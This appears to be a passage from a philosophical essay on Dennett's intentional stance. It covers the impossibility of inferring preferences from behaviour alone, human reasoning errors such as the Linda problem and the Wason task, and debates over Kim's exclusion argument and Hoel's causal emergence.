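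| Take cake and express regret, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Give later costs half their weight when tempted, and judge honestly afterwards | 2 for the taste, −3 for the later effect on his health | To stay healthy, but he is weak-willed |

Most people would choose the interpretation in which the man is weak-willed. When someone offers him cake, it seems worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 to him, so he takes it. Afterwards he counts the downside in full and gets 2 − 3 = −1, so he regrets it. But this pair isn't obviously simpler than the others, which require little more than a list of what he does.

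Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K. Given any pair that fits, a short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward") produces the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into one of the three degenerate pairs, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does. So for any pair (p, R) that fits,

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

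where c is small in any reasonable programming language. No pair can be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

Reversing a pair is also easy. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p changes the sign of every reward and then plans as p does. The weak-willed man can therefore also be described as someone who dislikes the taste of cake, wants to damage his health, and plans as if the opposite were true. The two descriptions are about equally complex, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them, even though hiding the cake would help him under only one of them.

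Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any reasonable pair is substantially more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that it must describe human error in detail, including why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. These are good reasons to expect complexity, but they do not prove the conjecture.

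Watching the man for longer wouldn't help either. If he pays a friend to hide the cake, most people would see this as strong evidence that he wants to stop eating it. But the degenerate pairs can be adjusted to fit this too, for instance by adding a reward of 1 for paying the friend. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude these pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs in the table, but allows a mixture that treats the man as wanting nothing in some situations and as getting exactly what he wants in others.

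An assistant that guessed wrong could do the man a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, it does at least half as badly as the worst case under some possible reward.

People usually agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they couldn't have derived from observation alone. Dennett makes such an assumption when he advises interpreters to begin with survival, food and the absence of pain, and so does Lewis when he relies on charity. The theorem is therefore compatible with their methods of interpretation, but it shows that a preference for simple explanations could not replace charity.

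One could object that a program for an "indifferent" planner may have a goal hidden in it. The shortest program that reproduces all the moves of a good chess computer probably looks ahead for positions that lead to checkmate. A planner that made the same moves "whatever the reward" would have to contain the same search. We could then use simplicity to show that the computer's behaviour is organised around checkmate, but not whether the computer wants checkmate or is an anti-rational machine that wants to avoid it. Dennett settles this by assuming from the start that the system is rational.

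His answer is convincing for the chess computer but less so for the man with the cake. The man's behaviour is organised around both taste and health, so what he wants depends on whether his mistake is taking the cake or regretting it. We can't work out which just by assuming that he is roughly rational.

### Attributing beliefs and goals together

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what world the man lives in and doesn't have to work out what he believes about it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) drop this assumption too in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They model a system only by how it responds to any sequence of inputs. An observer interprets the system by imagining an environment that gives it those inputs, along with a signal that sometimes marks success. The environment represents what the system believes, and the signal represents what it wants. Attributing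 these beliefs and wants to the system is permissible if its behaviour maximises the probability of at least one success in the imagined environment, which need not resemble the real one.

Every system has at least one permissible attribution. For example, in a hypothetical world where the system fails whatever it does, all behaviour is equally good, as it is when the reward is always zero.

McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic system, not just real agents, is uniquely optimal for some attribution, meaning that any other behaviour would do worse. One can always imagine a world in which doing anything other than what the system actually does forfeits success for ever. Dennett's lectern, for example, is uniquely optimal in a world where moving forfeits success. A system that acts at random can't be uniquely optimal, because its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours,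 and if the mixture is optimal, each of them does just as well. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper with the proofs, therefore questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from other things even in principle.

The second half of the theorem can fail for systems with limited memory. Suppose a driver must leave the motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he makes the same choice at every exit, he either leaves at the first or never leaves. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he has a one in four chance of leaving at the second. This random strategy is uniquely optimal for a driver with no memory, because any other probability of leaving gives him a lower chance.

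The framework also shows how much attributed beliefs can depend on attributed goals. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. With probability 0.9, it succeeds at its first step and enters room X, where pressing A would bring another success. Otherwise it enters room Y, where it must press B to succeed. It can't tell the rooms apart, but it should always press B, because if it is in X, it has already succeeded. Its behaviour therefore fits the belief that it is in Y, although it is probably in X.

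Decision theorists had already met a milder form of this problem. Their representation theorems show that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, we can describe the person as assigning probabilities and utilities and preferring whatever has the highest expected utility. McGregor and colleagues cite the philosopher Lyle Zynda, who discussed in 2000 how such descriptions are not unique. For example, we could replace each probability p with a strength of belief b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10, and say that the person weighs utilities by (b − 1)/9. Lewis's Karl would then believe to degree 9.1, not 0.9, that it will rain, and he would still take his umbrella. If preferences are the only evidence, we can't show that degrees of belief are really probabilities. The problem is milder in the classical theorems because fairly simple transformations relate the different descriptions,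 while the attributions that McGregor and colleagues allow can be completely unlike one another.

Looking inside the system can narrow the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and will lose only if he holds the other two tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please him by losing and have inferred from his manner that he will probably win. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. We would still have to know which parts of the program represent cards, which is the sort of question teleosemantics tries to answer.

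Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give a formal condition for interpreting a system's internal states as beliefs. If an observer interprets a state as a belief, the next state must represent that belief updated by Bayes' theorem on the input in between. Suppose a coin lands heads either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time, and a machine counts heads minus tails. Counts of 0, 1 and 2 could represent probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 9/10 that the coin favours heads, because these are the correct values when heads lead tails by those amounts. A machine that went back to 0 after the second head couldn't have those beliefs. The system's actions must also be optimal given its beliefs and goal. But the beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, so meeting these requirements can't show that the machine's beliefs are about a real coin.

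McGregor and colleagues say their framework lacks one crucial part of Dennett's idea, a way to rank permissible attributions as better or worse. They doubt it would often be useful to say that a system believes it will fail unless it does exactly what it does, and they suspect that limits on memory and computation may help explain why.

Dennett excludes the lectern because treating it as an agent predicts nothing we didn't already know, which suggests ranking attributions by how much they help us predict. If a man wants to go to Chicago and believes that his flight leaves at noon, we can predict what he will do if he hears that it now leaves at three. An observer who imagines a world where any other act forfeits success must already know what the man will do, so his attribution would rank below the ordinary one. The ranking would not help us choose between a pair (p, R) and its reverse (−p,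 −R), because they make the same predictions in every possible situation.

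## Whether people are rational enough to be interpreted as rational

Dennett can say that a chess computer wants checkmate because he assumes that it is rational. This assumption is riskier with people, who often reason badly and tend to make the same mistakes as one another. A predictor who assumes that people are rational will expect the right answer where most of them give a wrong one. If he expects the wrong answer, he seems to have dropped the assumption that Dennett says is needed to attribute beliefs at all. Someone using the intentional stance would then either mispredict people's errors or have no way of describing them.

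*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), an essay from the early 1980s, makes this objection with an ordinary mistake. A boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich the wrong change. Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't very good at sums yet. To interpret him as rational, Stich would have to suppose that the boy thinks a quarter is worth only 23 cents, or that he wants to cheat his customer out of two cents. An astronaut might also send his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid that he could see through the window. Desires can be irrational too. A man who knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives may still want the bar at the checkout.

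Stich thinks Dennett wavers between two accounts of faulty reasoning. Sometimes Dennett suggests that when someone reasons badly, he can't be coherently described in terms of beliefs, and we have to predict his behavior from the design stance instead. Elsewhere he seems willing to lower the ideal of rationality and attribute particular weaknesses to particular people. Both accounts face difficulties because the errors psychologists find in experiments are common and regular.

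### Linda, four cards and a disease

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet 85 per cent of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman think the students judged probability by how closely Linda resembled each description.

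Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording for another group to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 per cent still made the mistake. When they asked people which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 per cent chose the feminist bank teller. Even among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the mistake when they rated the statements on a scale.

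Expert knowledge of the subject did not help much either. Practising physicians ranked how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have various symptoms. On average across five such problems, 91 per cent rated the combination of an unlikely symptom and a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone.

Another well-known experiment is Peter Wason's selection task. People are shown four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, showing E, K, 4 and 7. They are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich 1985) reports that only five of 128 university students solved a problem of this kind. Most chose the equivalent of E alone, or of E and 4.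 Some who had chosen only the first card then saw that the last card broke the rule and agreed that the rule was false, but still insisted that they had needed to see only the first.

People do much better when the rule is about something familiar. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 out of 24 people got the right answer, although the logic was the same. A predictor therefore has to know what people are reasoning about, and can't just assume that they are bad at this form of reasoning.

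The way a question describes the options can also change what people choose. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 per cent preferred to save the 200. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. These are the same options, but 78 per cent of this group preferred the gamble.

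The two psychologists explain this with prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses relative to a starting point and each additional life matters a little less than the one before. In a version they estimated in 1992, the value of n lives saved is n^0.88. Leaving aside the theory's adjustment for how people weigh probabilities, saving 200 lives is worth about 106, more than a one-third chance of saving 600, which is worth about 93. Losing 400 lives counts as a loss of about 195 (before a multiplier that applies to all losses), worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600, which counts as about 186. The theory therefore predicts both choices, but it does so by making what people want depend on the wording of the question.

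Later experiments suggest that the effects are real but often smaller than they first appeared. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) repeated the disease problem with 36 groups totalling more than 6,000 people and found an effect about half the original size. *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk* (Ruggeri and colleagues, 2020) put the theory's original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The answers followed the original pattern on 94 per cent of the questions, though sometimes less strongly. The Linda result depends more on the circumstances. *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2009) found that fewer people made the mistake when they could earn a little money by answering correctly, and fewer still when they could consult others. Asking how many people out of a hundred fit each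 description, instead of asking for a probability, also greatly reduces the error.

### Whether the experiments can show irrationality

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment on reasoning could show that people are irrational. His article, *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, appeared in Behavioral and Brain Sciences (1981) with comments from Kahneman, Tversky, Wason, Stich and many others. In his view, we find out what good reasoning is by collecting people's intuitions about particular inferences and looking for the simplest principles that fit most of them. A psychologist describing people's basic ability to reason would use the same intuitions in the same way, and so would arrive at the same principles. He concluded that the ability itself can't be faulty, and that people make mistakes in using it because of inattention or poor memory, just as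 a fluent English speaker may utter an ungrammatical sentence.

Stich objects that people might differ in how they reason, as they differ in their dialects. Cohen would then have to say whose intuitions define good reasoning. If each person's own intuitions define it, even a stupid inference is right for anyone whose habits of thought support it. If the majority's do, most people can't be wrong about statistics, though many probably are. Stich thinks we defer to the intuitions of experts instead.

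The experiments give Cohen some support. Most of the untrained students accepted the rule about conjunctions in the abstract and didn't try to defend their answers. One said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." A group of physicians who discussed their mistakes seemed surprised and dismayed. But Tversky and Kahneman also showed 58 students an argument for each answer about Linda. The first was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the second was that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. 65 per cent of the students found the second argument more convincing, so their intuitions about the arguments were as bad as the original answers.

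Even if Cohen is right, this would help Dennett very little. A predictor wants to know what people will do, and a prediction that someone will reason correctly fails whether their mistake comes from inattention or from a faulty ability.

Davidson raises a different point, that we can recognise an error only against a background of mostly rational thought. Tversky and Kahneman's own work illustrates this. In 1980 they asked 93 people about the tennis player Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title. People ranked how likely he was, if he reached the next final, to lose the first set, and to lose the first set but win the match. The second can't be more likely, but 72 per cent ranked it higher. To check that people understood the statements, Tversky and Kahneman gave 56 others sequences of sets won and lost and asked which statements each sequence fitted. Almost everyone answered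 correctly. Without this evidence, one could suppose that the first group had meant something else by "and" or "but".

Davidson is right about this, but the background he needs is modest. People have to understand the words, know that a player can lose a set and win the match, and try to answer the question. They can do this without being ideally rational.

### What the boy at the lemonade stand believes

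Dennett replied to Stich in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). He supposes that the lemonade costs 12 cents and that the boy takes a quarter and gives back a dime and a penny, two cents too little. We expect the boy to look embarrassed and hand over two more cents when someone points this out, because we assume that he knows what coins are worth and wants to give the right change. He may have thought that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that a dime and a penny make 13 cents, or he may have just lost count. Dennett thinks there may be no exact answer to what the boy believed when he made the mistake, because the pattern that would make one set of beliefs correct breaks down where someone's rationality does.

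This reply is plausible for a momentary slip. If the boy would do the same sum correctly a minute later, there is little reason to say he believed that 25 minus 12 is 11. We would also expect this if beliefs are patterns, since a pattern can be missing from a small part of the data. The reply may work for the disease problem too, because someone who chooses differently when the same options are described differently may have no settled preference between them.

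But many of the people who read about Linda did have a definite opinion. They said that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, gave this a higher rating, would bet on it and could give a reason. Their mistake is part of a pattern that others can learn to predict. Dennett acknowledges that people predict lapses, as when someone watching chess says that a player will forget about his opponent's knight once the queen moves. Dennett calls such predictions "loose-jointed" and thinks that, with rigorous support, they would become predictions from the design or physical stance. This seems wrong for Linda, because the rule that people judge by resemblance depends on what they believe about feminists and bank tellers, so someone who applies it is still attributing beliefs.

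Stich proposes that we measure other people against ourselves instead of against an ideal. When we say that someone believes something, we mean that his state of mind is similar to the one that would lead us to say it. We can therefore still interpret someone who makes a familiar mistake, such as getting a sum wrong, but have difficulty when the mistake is incomprehensible. Stich imagines an employee called Otto whose job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. Otto sees the light, is paying attention and remembers the instruction, but says it just never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Most people would look for a hidden motive before accepting this. They would be much more forgiving towards Oscar, an engineer who failed to conclude from his data that there would be an explosion, if showing that the data implied this required a theorem that was only proved six months later.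 An ideally rational agent, however, would have drawn both conclusions equally readily.

Stich's account describes these reactions better than a standard of perfect rationality does, but it is less convincing when the other person reasons better than we do. The other 123 students did not find the five who solved the card problem hard to understand, and a chess player can interpret a computer that never makes the mistakes he does. We may start from ourselves but allow for improvements more readily than for strange errors. If so, interpretation still relies partly on some standard of good reasoning.

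### Evolution and minimal rationality

Dennett also argues from evolution that natural selection favours creatures with mostly true beliefs and good ways of reaching them. Stich replies that selection favours whatever helps an animal to reproduce, and false beliefs sometimes help. The psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After one experience the rats avoided that flavour, and other researchers got the same result when the radiation came as much as twelve hours later. If most illnesses in the wild don't come from food, rats that learn this way will usually be wrong about what made them ill, but avoiding the food may still be safer.

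One could describe the rat as rational, however. Suppose it thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the food is poisonous, but eating poison would be 100 times as bad for it as missing a meal. The expected harm from eating is then 10 times the harm of missing a meal, so the rat should avoid the food even though it thinks the food is probably harmless. The example therefore doesn't show that selection favours irrational behaviour, although Stich is right that selection doesn't guarantee true beliefs.

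His other example is harder to deal with. A certain toad learns after one attempt not to eat a foul-tasting millipede, but it keeps swallowing metal pellets rolled past it until it is full of them. Its way of choosing food works well in the wild but not in the laboratory. People may likewise use methods that served their ancestors well to judge things their ancestors never faced, such as the chance of a reactor failure.

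Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that a believer needs to make only some of the inferences that would be useful to it, and to take only some of the actions that would be appropriate given its beliefs and desires. Perfect rationality is impossible for anything finite. For example, to check whether 138 independent statements are consistent by trying every combination of true and false, you would have to examine 2¹³⁸, or about 3 × 10⁴¹, cases. A computer that checked each case in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the age of the universe.

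The astronaut, the boy and Oscar all meet Cherniak's requirement, which still excludes something whose supposed beliefs had no effect on what it did. But Cherniak doesn't say how many inferences are enough. Dennett had earlier objected that any fixed allowance for error would be like adding a rule to chess that a game is legal if it contains no more than k illegal moves. The comparison is weak because the rules of chess define a legal game, whereas a predictor only needs to know how often people go wrong and in what ways. A predictor can learn this by watching people, and doesn't need to choose a number k that separates believers from everything else.

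### Making the best use of a limited mind

A more recent approach is to work out what a perfectly rational designer would do with a mind that has limited time and memory. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, call a way of thinking resource-rational if, among the ways available to that mind, it gives the best results after counting the time and effort of thinking against it. A researcher specifies the problem and the mental operations available, works out the best way to use them, compares this with what people do, and revises the assumptions if necessary.

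For example, people who estimate a quantity by adjusting an initial guess tend to stop too soon. Suppose the guess is wrong by 16 units, each adjustment halves the error, and a person loses 1 point per unit of remaining error and 1.5 points per adjustment. The total loss is 16 points with no adjustments, 9.5 with one, 7 with two, 6.5 with three and 7 with four, so it is best to make three adjustments and accept an error of 2. If time becomes more valuable and the loss per adjustment rises to 3 points, it is best to stop after two, with an error of 4. In experiments published in 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues found that people did stay closer to their initial guesses when the penalty for time was higher, and moved further away when the penalty for errors was higher.

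Researchers can also account for particular biases when they infer what someone wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and temptation. One common model of temptation divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + d.

Suppose a man values a doughnut at 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 18. The doughnut shop is three steps from his home, and the café is two steps past the shop. At home, the doughnut is worth 10/4 = 2.5 to him and the café 18/6 = 3, so he sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the café only 18/3 = 6, so he goes in. If he had foreseen this, he could have taken a back street that reaches the café in six steps. At home, that plan is worth 18/7, or about 2.6, which is more than the doughnut's 2.5.

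Suppose a man either goes into a doughnut shop or takes a back street to avoid passing it. An observer who doesn't allow for temptation will conclude that he prefers doughnuts if he goes in, and will have trouble explaining the detour if he takes the back street. An observer who allows for temptation can attribute the same preferences to him in both cases. When Evans and colleagues showed people choices of this kind, people gave explanations similar to the second observer's. A program that infers preferences in this way still relies on its designers to decide in advance which biases are possible, since behaviour alone can't show which of a man's choices are mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

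With enough such allowances, the assumption of rationality could become empty. If theorists decide how much effort thinking takes after seeing what someone did, they can make anything look like the best use of a limited mind. To say something about people, they have to estimate that effort independently, for example by measuring memory in a different task, or use their estimate to predict what will happen when the stakes change. People make fewer mistakes about Linda when money is at stake, which fits the view that they save effort on unimportant questions. The physicians' errors are harder to explain this way, since judging symptoms is their job, although nobody's health depended on the questionnaire.

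Dennett's compression test also limits the allowances an interpreter can make for mistakes. Recording the answers of the 142 students who read about Linda one by one takes 142 bits. A code that gives each student a 95 per cent chance of being right takes about 525 bits, because unlikely answers need more bits and 121 of the students were wrong. If you have learned from similar problems to expect an answer based on resemblance nine times out of ten, you need only about 88 bits, plus the bits to state that rule. The rule is worth stating because it also covers the physicians and the predictions about Borg. A separate allowance for each person's mistakes would take as many bits as it saved.

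By this test, perfect rationality is a good starting point for predicting what mathematicians will say about seven times five, but a bad one for predicting what people will say about Linda. Stich is therefore right that we can attribute beliefs without assuming perfect rationality. Dennett can keep the intentional stance without that assumption, but he then has to learn from experience how, and how far, people fall short of the ideal.

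## Whether descriptions of agents carry causal information that physics lacks

A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Beliefs and desires might likewise predict what people do without causing it. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) that this follows if beliefs are something beyond physical states, because physical causes already account for every movement a person makes. Some philosophers reply that a belief is often a better candidate for the cause of an action than the brain state underlying it. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), claiming that a coarse description of a system can contain more causal information than a complete physical one.

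### Kim's exclusion argument

Suppose that Anna takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain. Kim's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anna's belief depends on physical facts, so she could not have believed something else unless something physical had also been different.
2. The belief is not the same thing as her brain state, since a different brain state could also have been a belief that it will rain.
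3. The movement of her arm has a sufficient physical cause, which includes her brain state.
4. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases, as when two marksmen hit the same man at once.
5. Therefore, Anna's belief did not cause her arm to move.

Kim did not want to accept this conclusion. He thought the argument was a reason to reject the second premise and reduce beliefs to physical states. But that reduction is awkward for anyone who thinks, as Dennett does, that a Martian with a completely different brain could share Anna's belief.

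The argument also seems to prove too much. It doesn't rely on anything special about minds, so it would equally show that genes don't cause diseases, because their molecules do all the causing. Block pointed out in 2003 that if physics has no bottom level, the argument would leave no causal powers at any level. The fourth premise seems the most doubtful, because a belief and the brain state it depends on are not separate the way two marksmen are.

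### Which cause makes the difference

According to James Woodward's interventionist theory, set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), one thing causes another if you could change the second by intervening on the first. This distinguishes causes from mere predictors. A barometer reading, for example, predicts a storm but doesn't cause it, since moving the needle by hand wouldn't change the weather.

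There may be several things you could intervene on to change an effect, and some fit the effect better than others. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. Scarlet was enough to make it peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. Yablo says redness is proportional to the effect because it includes what mattered to the pigeon and nothing else.

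Christian List and Peter Menzies turned a similar idea into a test in 2009. On their account, one thing makes a difference to another if the second would happen with the first and not without it. Let N be the exact pattern of activity in Anna's neurons. Without N, she would probably have had a slightly different pattern that was also a belief that it will rain, and she would still have taken the umbrella. Without the belief, she would have left it at home. The belief therefore passes the test and N fails, so the brain state is excluded rather than the belief. This result depends on how Anna's brain works. If even a tiny change to N would have made her leave the umbrella, N would have made the difference instead.

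Kim could reply that making a difference is not the same as causing. N set off the nerve impulses that moved Anna's arm, and the belief added no extra push. List and Menzies can agree that there was no extra push. Their sense of "cause" is the one that matters to somebody who wants to change what Anna does, and the one scientists test for in a randomised trial. But it won't satisfy someone who wants beliefs to have powers beyond those of the brain.

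Another objection draws on interventionism's own method. To test whether something is a cause, you normally change it while holding other possible causes fixed. You can't change Anna's belief while holding her brain fixed, so it seems you can never show that the belief, rather than the brain state, made the difference. *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* argues that the beliefs we attribute from the intentional stance are real causes, and defends this view against an exclusion argument of this sort. Woodward answers that you should hold fixed only what could vary independently of the thing you are testing. This seems right, since nobody tests the effects of a gas's temperature while holding the motion of every molecule fixed.

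Dennett took a similar view in a footnote to "Real Patterns", after several readers of a draft thought he was denying that beliefs have causal powers. He imagines a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will attract more people in New York than in Tokyo, because more of those who see it in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing its colour or typeface will matter less than changing what it seems to mean. One could add that a sign in Japanese would fill the restaurant in Tokyo, although the two signs have little in common physically.

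Dennett says that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has thereby found a causal power. That would be wrong about predictive patterns in general, as the barometer shows, but Dennett also says that experimenters can test for the difference by manipulating variables. A restaurant owner can do that by changing the sign, so the example is good evidence that what people believe affects what they do. It doesn't show that physics leaves anything out, because someone who could track every particle in the street would also predict the crowd. But he might not notice that only the meaning of the sign mattered.

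### Effective information

Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced the theory of causal emergence in 2013. Their measure, effective information, is how many bits a system's next state carries about its present state when you choose the present state at random, giving every state an equal chance. It is

EI = H(E) − H(E|C).

H(E) is the entropy of the next state, or the average number of bits you need to record it. H(E|C) is the average number you still need if you know which state you chose. In an example of Hoel's, a light switch that reliably turns a bulb on and off has 1 bit of effective information, and a dial that reliably sets a bulb to any of 256 levels has 8. Effective information is lower when noise lets the same state lead to different results, or when many states lead to the same result.

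Consider a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves at random to one of those three. From state 4, it never moves. If you set the system to each state equally often, its next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so H(E) is 2 bits. Three-quarters of the time, you will have chosen a state whose successor is random among three, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits to record. The effective information is therefore

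2 − 0.75 log₂ 3 ≈ 0.81 bits.

We can group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and call state 4 B. A is always followed by A, and B by B. If you set the system to A and B equally often, the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description has more effective information than the detailed one, even though it leaves out which of the three states in A the system is in.

Hoel compares this to the codes engineers use to send messages over a noisy line. If several signals stand for the same message, noise can turn one signal into another without changing the message. In the four-state system, noise moves the system between states within A but never from A to B.

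The same thing can happen without any noise. Hoel describes a network of six logic gates, each of which turns on only if both of its inputs were on. The network is deterministic, but many of its states lead to the same next state. It has 2.43 bits of effective information in full detail and 3 bits when he groups its states to maximize effective information. Different states can also lead to the same next state in Conway's Game of Life, where a grid with one cell on and a grid with none are both followed by an empty grid.

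### Setting the states equally often

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, argues that the gain is only "a normalization issue". You set the four-state system to state 4 a quarter of the time in the detailed description, but half the time in the coarse one, where state 4 is one of only two options. The comparison therefore changes both the description and how often you set the system to each state.

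If you set the system to state 4 half the time in the detailed description too, and to each of the other states a sixth of the time, then H(E) is about 1.79 bits and H(E|C) is about 0.79, so the next state carries exactly 1 bit of information about the present one. You could also make the two descriptions match by setting the system to B only a quarter of the time.

| How often you set the system to state 4 | Detailed description | Coarse description |
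|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The coarse description has no advantage in either row. Aaronson points out that this holds in general, because anyone who knows a system's exact state can work out which group that state belongs to. A larger example makes the problem more obvious. If 999 states move at random among themselves and one stays put, the effective information is about 0.01 bits in full detail and 1 bit after grouping. The first figure is tiny mainly because you rarely set the system to the state that stays put.

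In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel replied that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. Aaronson also published a response from Hoel but stood by his criticism. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports that coarse descriptions score higher on many other measures of causation, and under several choices of how often to set each state. The one exception was effective information for the whole system when each state occurred at its natural frequency. Aaronson had this case in mind, so the paper largely confirms his point about the original measure.

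Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, gives a better reason for not matching the two descriptions. If the settings of a coarse description had to come from the detailed one, you would have to account for the number of atoms in a light switch and a bulb to measure how strongly the switch affects the bulb. This is a good reason to set the switch to on and off equally often. But you can also choose the arrangements of its atoms so that on and off come up equally often in the detailed description, which will then again have at least as much information as the coarse one.

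Hoel names Frederick Eberhardt, Lin Lin Lee and Aaronson as critics of his use of equal settings. Equal settings also cause a problem within a group of states. To set a system to a group, Hoel sets it to each member equally often and averages the results, but the members can have different effects. In one of his examples, seven states lead to one another with quite different probabilities, yet grouping them raises the effective information from 0.81 bits to 1 bit.

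This matters for beliefs and desires because everyday categories are often loose. Suppose "wants a drink" covers both thirst and a craving for whisky. If you give a man this desire, what he does will depend on which of the two you give him, and an average of the two may not describe anything he would do. A cause that is proportional in Yablo's sense should not be ambiguous in this way. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), some later versions of the theory require that a coarse description have a high score and that its states predict the detailed states to a chosen accuracy.

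In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, the philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020) thinks that effective information is a useful measure of when a coarse description helps, but that redescribing a system changes nothing in it. Any intervention on a coarse state is also an intervention on a detailed one, so there is no additional causal process at the higher level. He compares Hoel's coarse descriptions to Dennett's real patterns. They let us make predictions we could not otherwise make, although someone who could track every detail could make them too. Dewhurst adds that if causation is nothing more than informational relationships of this kind, they may be all the higher-level causation anyone could want.

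### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel now says that the original mathematics had flaws, including the choice of effective information as the measure. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, he starts from two ideas that he finds in most measures of causation. A cause is sufficient to the extent that the effect follows when it occurs, and necessary to the extent that the effect doesn't happen without it. These closely resemble List and Menzies's two conditions. For a whole system with n states, he generalises them as

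determinism = 1 − H(E|C) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n.

A description's new score is its determinism minus its degeneracy. This equals its effective information (EI) divided by log₂ n, the maximum EI for a system with n states.

Hoel also stops looking for a single best level. He follows a path from the most detailed description to coarser ones and credits each with whatever it adds to the score. One path through the four-state system groups states 1 and 2, then adds state 3 to the group.

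| Description | Effective information | New score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four states separate | 0.81 bits | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 and 2 grouped | 0.92 bits | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 1, 2 and 3 grouped | 1 bit | 1 | 0.42 |

The detailed description keeps its own causal contribution, and the coarser ones add to it. Hoel considers this an improvement on his original theory, in which the best coarse description could exclude the detailed one, much as physical causes exclude beliefs in Kim's argument. He also measures how evenly the gains are spread along the path. This measure, which he calls emergent complexity, is the entropy of the gains as shares of the total. Here it is about 0.87 bits out of a possible 1.

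The 0.17 in the middle row depends on an arbitrary choice of which states to group first. States 1, 2 and 3 behave identically, so you could have started by grouping 2 and 3, and that group would have received the 0.17 instead. Hoel acknowledges that relying on one path is a limitation. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) extends the theory to the full set of possible descriptions, but the result still depends on how likely you assume each cause to be.

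Hoel also discards groupings that misrepresent how a system develops. Suppose state 1 always leads to 2, 2 leads to 3, and 3 leads to itself. If you group 1 and 2, one of the two states leads out of the group, so the coarse description gives the system a one in two chance of staying at each step, and a one in four chance of still being there after two steps. In fact, it will always have left by then. Hoel tests for such errors by starting from every state and comparing the coarse and detailed descriptions over five steps.

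Most published criticism seems to be about the original theory, but Aaronson's objection still applies in part. Hoel claims that the new score can show a gain even when the settings of the two descriptions match, and this is true of the four-state system. If you set the system to state 4 half the time in both descriptions, each carries 1 bit. The new score divides this by 2 for the detailed description, which has four states, and by 1 for the coarse description, which has two. The scores are therefore 0.5 and 1, and the gain comes entirely from the division.

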